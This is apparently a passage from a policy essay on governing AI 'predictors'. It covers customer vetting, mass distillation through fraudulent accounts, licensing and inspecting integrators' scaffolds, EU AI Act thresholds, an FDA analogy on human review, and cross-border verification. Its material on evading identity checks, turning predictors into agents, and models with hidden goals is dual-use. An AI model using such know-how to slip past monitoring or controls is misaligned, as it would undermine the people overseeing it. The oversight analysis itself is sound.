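Customers can evade identity checks on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to copy its abilities into their own models. Anthropic's rules on location and ownership barred all three companies from its service. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

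The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three firms. If they are roughly right, each account averaged about 670 exchanges. Even an account that sent all of them in one day would have stayed under the earlier example of a 1,000-question daily cap, so a limit on each account would have done little against so many accounts.

Identity checks can still be useful. Opening an ordinary account usually requires much less than a passport, and 24,000 genuine-looking passports would be far more expensive to obtain than 24,000 email addresses. Anthropic also eventually found the accounts, but large-scale copying requires millions of answers, which gives a provider a lot of activity to notice. A program that sends three questions a day needs only one account, and one false identity is much easier to get than thousands.

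Someone other than the verified customer may also be using an account. Inc. Russia reports that the Claude allowance of Grant de Swardt, a British consultant, kept shrinking while he wasn't working. Anthropic found that somebody had used a stolen login to connect his account to an outside service that was handling other people's requests. De Swardt had paid and was who he said he was, but he couldn't see an itemized record of what the account was doing.

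Anthropic's November policy tries to address some of this by contract. It forbids customers to resell subscriptions through outside services or to misrepresent their end users when they build Claude into a product, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026). These terms help against integrators that want to keep their contracts, but not against people who never agreed to them, such as the thief who used de Swardt's account.

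### A provider earns from the use it must police

Even a provider that could spot agents might not want to enforce the clause against them. Suppose a predictor costs one cent a question. The analyst who asks 40 questions a day brings in 40 cents, while a simple planner that weighs 10 candidates for each of 100 decisions brings in $10. Banning the planner would lose the provider as much revenue as losing 25 analysts, possibly to a competitor with looser vetting. Banning the coffee program would lose only 3 cents a day, but if an employee's hour costs $50, one hour spent investigating the café chain would cost as much as the chain pays in about four and a half years.

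The events of 2026 give this argument some support. Anthropic worked hard to find and block outside agents when they ran on flat subscriptions and cost it money, but welcomed the same agents on the API, where customers paid for usage. It paused enforcement when that began to look expensive. The Decoder infers that a price war with OpenAI and Anthropic's planned stock market listing led to the pause. OpenCode's creator had already said he would work with OpenAI to support its subscribers, so a rival was ready to take the customers. In the Cursor case, Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI didn't want to abandon a popular tool while trying to raise revenue before its own listing.

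These cases show companies tightening or loosening enforcement for reasons unrelated to safety. They don't show that either company would ignore a no-agent rule if it had one, since both were making ordinary business decisions about uses they allow in principle.

A provider might also enforce the clause too strictly against its competitors. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analyst firm's comment written before the reversal, argues that withdrawing access makes access a competitive instrument, and that OpenAI's own programming tool stood to benefit. If a predictor's provider also sold ordering software, it could find breaches in rival integrators' products and overlook the same features in its own.

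The law could make the provider liable for harm done by agents built on its predictor, which would give it a reason to look for them before they did any damage. But if the provider is liable only for agents it knew about, it is better off not looking, and if it is liable regardless of what it knew, it would have to pay even when customers had deceived it. Liability also works poorly for harms so large that no company could pay for them.

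A provider that tolerated agents would also risk losing its exemption. Suppose it earns $5 million a year from forbidden agents and the exemption is worth $500 million. If the yearly chance of losing the exemption is 0.5%, the expected loss is $2.5 million a year, so tolerating the agents is still profitable. At 2%, the expected loss is $10 million and it no longer is. The threat therefore works only if someone is reasonably likely to discover the agents. It may also be too severe to be believable, because a regulator would hesitate to punish a few hundred bad customers by shutting down a service that thousands of honest firms depend on. Fines that rise with the number of breaches would be easier to impose.

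An *outside audit* could supply the missing probability. An auditor could pick customers at random, check whether the provider had followed up on its own alarms, and compare how it treats rivals with how it treats its own products. In a case like Cursor's, the auditor could read the unpublished protections and check whether anyone was applying them. The audit would help only if the auditor's fee didn't depend on the provider's goodwill. The auditor would also start from the provider's records, which don't show what customers do with the answers they get, and would find fewer failures if the provider kept fewer records.

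### What vetting cannot show

The café chain would pass every check described so far. Its owners live in the country where it trades, its director has a valid passport, it pays its bills, and it has never tried to hide anything. A provider would gladly put it in a trusted tier. Its programmer could still write the ordering program, and might not realize that the clause in a contract signed by someone in finance applied to it.

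Vetting establishes who the customer is and perhaps what they have done before. It can exclude people with a record of fraud and firms controlled by a hostile government, who may well have the worst goals, so it would be quite useful if deliberate attacks were the main concern. But it doesn't establish whether a customer's software is an agent, and honest firms have as much reason as any others to build an agent to automate a chore.

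A customer's use of the AI can also change after the provider has checked it. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years before it lost confidence in Cursor's owner. A change of ownership is public, but customers don't announce when a manager stops reading the morning forecast and lets the program place the order. The provider could ask every customer once a year whether any program acts on the AI's answers. Honest customers who understood the question would say so, but a café chain that had bought its ordering program from an integrator might not know.

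## Licensing and inspecting the firms that build on the predictor

The integrator knows what the café chain's ordering program does because it wrote the program. If it sells the same program to 400 chains, an inspector can learn something about all of them by reading the code once. A government could therefore require integrators to hold a licence.

A contract binds only the firms that sign it, and the provider decides whether to enforce it. Under a licensing system, a public authority sets the conditions, and a firm may not sell its product without permission. The authority can send inspectors, demand documents, impose fines and withdraw the licence. An integrator that loses its licence can't get around the ban by switching providers, at least within the same country. The authority also earns nothing from the integrator's queries, so it lacks the provider's financial motive for lax enforcement,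 although it may be short of staff or too friendly with the firms it oversees.

Integrators' licences address only goals that customers supply. Checks for hidden goals would need a separate licence for the provider.

### What a licence could require

An applicant would start by giving the inspector the scaffold's code, its settings and a list of the accounts it can use. The inspector would then trace where each answer goes. In the coffee program, the scaffold receives the answer 0.83, compares it with 90%, and uses the result to decide whether to place an order. The settings matter as much as the code, because changing one line in them can turn "ask the manager" into "order automatically".

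LawZero's requirement that explicit, audited criteria govern a scaffold's choices is a useful model. Bengio and colleagues accept criteria such as accuracy on fixed data, results on fixed tests, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. But they wrote the requirement for the provider's own scaffold and left rules for other scaffolds, including more agentic ones, to future work.

Whether an integrator's program passes depends on how strictly the authority reads the requirement. If the criteria only had to be explicit, the coffee program would pass even though it is an agent, because "cheapest wholesaler above 90%" is explicit and an auditor could confirm in an afternoon that the program follows it. If the licence allowed only criteria like those on LawZero's list, the coffee program would fail, but so would most commercial software, because customers buy software to get something they want.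 A licence would probably have to require explicit criteria and separately limit what the program may do.

Requiring explicit criteria would still exclude some designs, such as those in which a language model proposes the actions. The code shows where the program calls the model, but not why the model suggests one action and leaves out another.

The inspector also has to confirm that customers run the code she read. The integrator could publish a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters a single character. A café chain's copy should have the same hash. This works for software that customers install, but an integrator that runs the program on its own servers could report the right hash and run something else.

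The licence could require a named person to approve each answer before it is acted on. An inspector can interview a named person, whereas a policy that "staff review all orders" may mean that nobody does. The licence would also need to give that person the authority to refuse and limit how many decisions they handle in an hour. For an ordering program, that person works for the café chain, not the integrator, so the integrator can only build an approval screen that nobody can skip.

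Logs would record each question, answer, proposed action and decision, with the time. They are most useful when the inspector can compare them with records that somebody else holds. If the integrator's log shows 1,200 questions in a month and the provider counted 40,000, the log is missing most of what the program did. (Privacy law and no-logging contracts would limit this comparison.)

Licensed software will soon change, so the integrator would have to give notice of changes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how older industries handle this. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft. In Europe, a company can notify regulators of minor changes to a medicine but needs their approval before making major ones.

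An integrator could be free to reword a screen but need approval before removing the manager's confirmation, letting the program make payments, or adding a second AI to propose actions. A firm that releases 20 updates a week, or about 1,000 a year, would presumably decide for itself which ones are minor, so the inspector would need to check a sample of those.

Finally, the same duties would have to apply on resale. EU food law requires each business to know who supplied a product and whom it supplied. With a similar rule, an inspector could trace a bad order from the café chain to a reseller, the integrator and the provider, even though none of them knew the whole chain. One firm with poor records can prevent a full trace. If each of the four firms independently has a 90% chance of keeping complete records, the inspector can trace the whole chain about 66% of the time. EU sellers of certain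 chemicals that can be used to make explosives must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, and report suspicious purchases. An integrator could have a similar duty towards resellers.

These conditions wouldn't cover the café chain in the original example. Its own programmer wrote the ordering code, and it doesn't supply software to anyone else, so it isn't an integrator. A law could also cover software that firms write for themselves, but then thousands of businesses would need a licence even to automate a routine task. It might be enough to make them register, perhaps only if their program could do serious damage.

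### Whether to regulate integrators at all

Williams and colleagues ask whether governments should regulate *downstream developers*, by which they mean anyone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model. Scaffolding counts as a modification, so their definition covers integrators and also the café chain's programmer. They compare three approaches, which a government could combine:

| Approach | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
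|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | The regulator can act directly against a dangerous modification, and honest firms know their duties | There are very many firms, small ones bear the heaviest burden, and they may know too little about the model to judge the risk |
| Make the model's developer deal with the risk | There are few such developers, and many already monitor and restrict customers | They can't foresee every modification, may forbid useful ones, and may watch customers too closely |
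| Rely on liability law or voluntary guidance | Governments don't need a larger regime, and liability can cover risks that nobody foresaw | Courts usually act after the harm, victims may struggle to prove who caused it, and firms can ignore guidance |

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance as a minimum. Once governments regulate the developers of powerful models, they say, those developers should also have to consider what customers might do to the models. They would add duties for downstream developers only if some of them could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This is a much more cautious approach to regulation than licensing every integrator.

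One reason for caution is that Williams and colleagues found verified examples of concrete harm from downstream changes "surprisingly scarce". They suggest it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm, and that journalists reporting on misuse seldom check whether anyone had changed the model. Their best candidates are deepfakes, some of which people plausibly made with modified image generators.

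The scarcity is a fair argument against an expensive regime today, but it says less about a predictor that could estimate the result of almost any action, since nobody has sold one. It also predates Anthropic's report of the attackers who used Claude Code against about thirty targets. (Those attackers would hardly have applied for a licence.)

Williams and colleagues also sketch a test for deciding which downstream developers should have duties. It asks:

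1. Does the regime already cover the original model?
2. If so, did the developer knowingly make a significant change to the model's safeguards?
3. If not, does the developer have another reason to think the modification could create an unacceptable risk?

A developer that meets the first condition and either of the others would have to register and show that the risk is still acceptable or that it has dealt with the risk.

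An exemption for predictors could make this test fail at the first question. If "exempt" means that the regime doesn't cover the predictor, nobody who builds on it has any duties, however dangerous the result. The exemption would have to be a conditional permission that keeps the predictor within the regime. Even then, only the third question could catch a more dangerous program of the same kind as the coffee program, which doesn't change the predictor's safeguards. That question depends on the developer's own judgment of the risk, although Williams and colleagues suggest signs that a regulator could specify, such as a warning from the model's developer or a large gain in ability on high-risk tasks.

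### Models and systems in EU law

The European Union's AI Act already divides duties between a firm that develops a general-purpose model and another that builds it into a product for the EU market. The developer keeps the duties for the model, while the other firm takes on those for the system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

Under the EU AI Act, a model's provider must give system builders documentation on the model's capabilities, limits, acceptable uses and integration, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report incidents. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

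Under the Act, an integrator's duties depend largely on what its system is for. Ordering coffee is not a high-risk use, so an integrator that sold the coffee program would have few duties, even if no person approved the orders.

A predictor may not count as a general-purpose model. The Commission's rough test is whether the model's training used more than 10²³ computing operations and whether it can generate language, images or video. A predictor that returns only probabilities generates none of these. But the test is only a guide, and a model that can perform a wide range of tasks may still qualify.

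#### The one-third threshold

A firm that modifies a model can become a model provider itself. The underlying question is whether it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use training compute, the number of calculations done in training, as an indication:

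training compute used for the modification / training compute of the original model > 1/3

If the original developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a modifier reaches the threshold at 10²⁵. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. The European Commission expects few modifiers to reach it, and notes that the guidelines are not legally binding.

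Scaffolding involves no training, so the numerator is zero. The fraction is therefore zero both for a program that displays a forecast and for one that trades shares all night.

Counting the operations used to *run* the model would hardly help. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a predictor with 100 billion parameters would use about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations on a question of 1,000 tokens. The three-step planner in the earlier example sends it 55,500 such questions, which takes about 10¹⁹ operations. The fixed threshold for a model with systemic risk is about 300,000 times higher.

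Yet a scaffold can improve a system as much as a lot of extra training. Williams and colleagues describe a measure by Davidson and colleagues called *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more training compute a model would need to improve by the same amount. Davidson and colleagues studied several ways of improving a finished model, including scaffolding and tool use. Most had gains above five, and many had gains above twenty. A scaffold with a gain of five would still count as zero under the one-third rule. A regulator could base its threshold on the gain instead, but someone would have to test each modified system, and the result would depend on the benchmark.

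The threshold works reasonably well for its intended purpose of sparing small modifiers the duties of a model developer. It wasn't designed to detect agents, so an inspector of integrators would need another way to detect them.

#### Guidance on agents in 2026

The Commission has since addressed agents directly. In May 2026, the law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reported that the Commission's updated answers confirm that the Act covers them. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category. An agent normally contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems both apply.

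The Act's bans on harmful manipulation therefore cover agents. The duties for high-risk systems, which start in December 2027 and August 2028, also cover them. New transparency rules apply to agents that deal with people or generate content, and the Commission's final guidelines on those rules specifically address agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*.

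The European Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when it decides whether the model poses systemic risk. A predictor that only answers questions would look harmless by both criteria, because customers add the autonomy and tools later. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven legal and policy frameworks and argue that such definitions misidentify the source of agency, which is the loop, the permissions and the code around a model. In their view, a highly advanced model that only generates text has no agency. They also argue that the Act's distinction between a system's *provider*, who develops it, and its *deployer*, who uses it, breaks down when a deployer puts a freely available model in a loop and connects it to a live database.

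That criticism seems partly right. The Act can treat a firm that builds a system for its own use as the system's provider, so the firm can still have a legal role. But the firm's duties depend mostly on the system's purpose, which may not change when the firm removes a human approval step. An exemption for predictors would therefore need a rule about the approval step itself.

### An exemption that depends on a doctor

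US medical law has an exemption that depends on whether a person can check a program's advice. This is only an analogy for predictors, since the exemption concerns medical devices and Congress didn't write it with AI agents in mind.

Software that helps diagnose or treat disease is usually a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision-support software, provided that it meets four criteria:

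1. It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic devices or similar patterns.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation when she decides about a patient.

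A program that recommends an antibiotic may qualify if it shows the laboratory results and guideline behind the recommendation, because a doctor can then check the reasoning. It fails the fourth criterion if it shows only the drug's name. FDA guidance also recommends that the maker describe the program's data, method and testing in plain language.

A manager can't review the basis of a prediction given only as a number, such as 0.83. A similar condition would therefore require the predictor's provider to supply explanations, even though planners could use them too.

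The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to let doctors do. An inspector can judge that largely from the screens and documents, without visiting a hospital. But doctors who can review a recommendation may not do so, and the exemption doesn't require anyone to measure how often they do.

People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, which researchers call *automation bias*. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. The exemption doesn't cover software that reads mammograms, but the experiment is still relevant because every radiologist could have checked the suggestion against the image.

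In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives one answer instead of several options, and when a decision is urgent. In January 2026, it revised the guidance to say it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria. Congress hadn't changed the law. An agency's enforcement decisions could change the practical limits of an exemption for predictors in the same way.

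An inspector could test a firm's human check by having the program insert a few deliberately bad orders and cancel them afterwards. If a careful manager catches 80% of bad orders, she has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of missing five in a row (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). A manager who approves all five is probably not reading them. The test would have to be a surprise, and a person would have to be able to recognize the bad orders without the predictor's help.

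### Inspection across borders

A provider in Canada might supply an integrator in Ireland that sells to café chains in Brazil. An inspector from one of these countries has no automatic right to enter offices in the others, so their governments would need an agreement and a way to verify that everyone kept it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that could check large-scale AI development and deployment, even in countries determined to cheat. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses similar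 methods and adds that physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready.

Inspectors could use the hardware to check which model and code a predictor's provider ran in its data centre, and so whether it had applied its guardrail. Scher and Thiergart describe protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. An inspector could use these to confirm that customers are using the model she tested, without seeing its weights.

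The hardware methods don't cover the integrator. Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, whereas the coffee program runs on an ordinary office computer. The questions it sends to the provider's data centre are normal use of the model. One proposal that Scher and Thiergart favour would restrict the data passing in and out of groups of chips so that the chips could answer questions but not join a large training run. This wouldn't stop a customer's loop, which needs only the answers.

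| Method | Use at the provider | Use at the integrator | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Could show which model and code ran | None for a scaffold on ordinary computers | Some versions are common, but a determined state could probably get round them |
| Data taps and power sensors | Could reveal undeclared work on the chips | None | Need substantial research and testing |
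| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could reveal false training records | Could reveal a hidden second version of the code | Usable soon, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| National intelligence work | Could reveal hidden data centres | Probably too costly except for the largest threats | In use for other purposes, but other countries can't easily check the findings |
| Visits by inspectors | Can cover chips, records and staff | Can cover code, settings and logs | Usable now where the host country allows entry |

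Methods that rely on people to report violations work best in large organizations. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 99.4%. If only three know, perhaps a programmer and two managers, the chance is about 14%.

Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring the use of a deployed model is difficult because inspectors would have to know about all of it. They suggest keeping the model's weights inside one well-protected data centre and watching that data centre closely. This would let inspectors count every question put to the model, but not see what happened to the answers.

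Governments could get around part of the border problem by forbidding the provider to serve any integrator, wherever located, that lacked a licence from a recognized authority. The EU already requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union, and a licence could require the same of foreign integrators. But a licensed firm could pass the predictor's answers to an unlicensed one abroad, and some countries might license anyone who paid.

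### Costs and market concentration

Williams and colleagues report that the number of organizations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. If an inspection takes five working days, one inspector can do about 44 a year, and inspecting all 18,000 firms every year would take roughly 400 inspectors. Inspecting a random 5% would take about 20. Each firm could expect a visit only once in 20 years, so either the penalties would have to be high or the inspectors would need tips and provider records to choose better targets.

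Integrators' costs matter more for competition. Suppose a licence costs a firm $50,000 a year in paperwork, logging and legal advice. A firm with 1,000 customers can recover that by charging each $50 more. A firm with ten customers would have to charge each $5,000 more, and would probably close or operate without a licence. Williams and colleagues expect regulation of downstream developers to hit small firms hardest. They also warn that if many firms suddenly need safety work, a shortage of experts could lower its quality.

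Putting all the duties on the provider would spare small firms the paperwork but give the provider more power over them. The provider might ban whole types of product to protect itself, including products that compete with its own. It could also escape rules that cover only model developers by setting up a subsidiary to do what the parent is barred from doing.

Lighter requirements for low-risk products would reduce these costs. The authority could let integrators register a program online if it only displays forecasts, and require a full license for programs that spend large sums, control machinery or let another AI choose the actions. Some integrators would then understate what their products do, so the authority would still need to inspect registered products occasionally.

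### If the weights are public

The provider can no longer act as gatekeeper once it publishes the model's weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the predictor without an account, rate limits, guardrails or a provider's record of the questions. Williams and colleagues note that many of the duties they consider for model developers would then be impractical.

A government could still require a licence to *sell* a product built on the predictor. Established companies would mostly comply, because they have offices, bank accounts and customers who might complain. A swindler, or a café chain that downloaded the weights for its own use, would be much harder to find.

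Public weights also let customers turn the predictor into an agent with little further training. Williams and colleagues report that such fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute of the original training, so a trading firm that used its profits as the training signal would stay far below the EU's one-third threshold. An inspector who had approved the original model would have no reason to know that the new one existed.

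The EU AI Act exempts providers of qualifying free and open-source models from documenting them for authorities and system builders, unless the model poses systemic risk. This makes sense for modest models, whose details anyone can examine. For a very capable predictor, a regime that relied on licensed integrators would probably have to grant the exemption only if the weights were kept private and well protected.

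That condition would have a drawback. If the weights were public, independent researchers could look for hidden goals without the provider's permission and might find something the provider and the inspector had missed. The provider could then correct the problem in its next version, but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.
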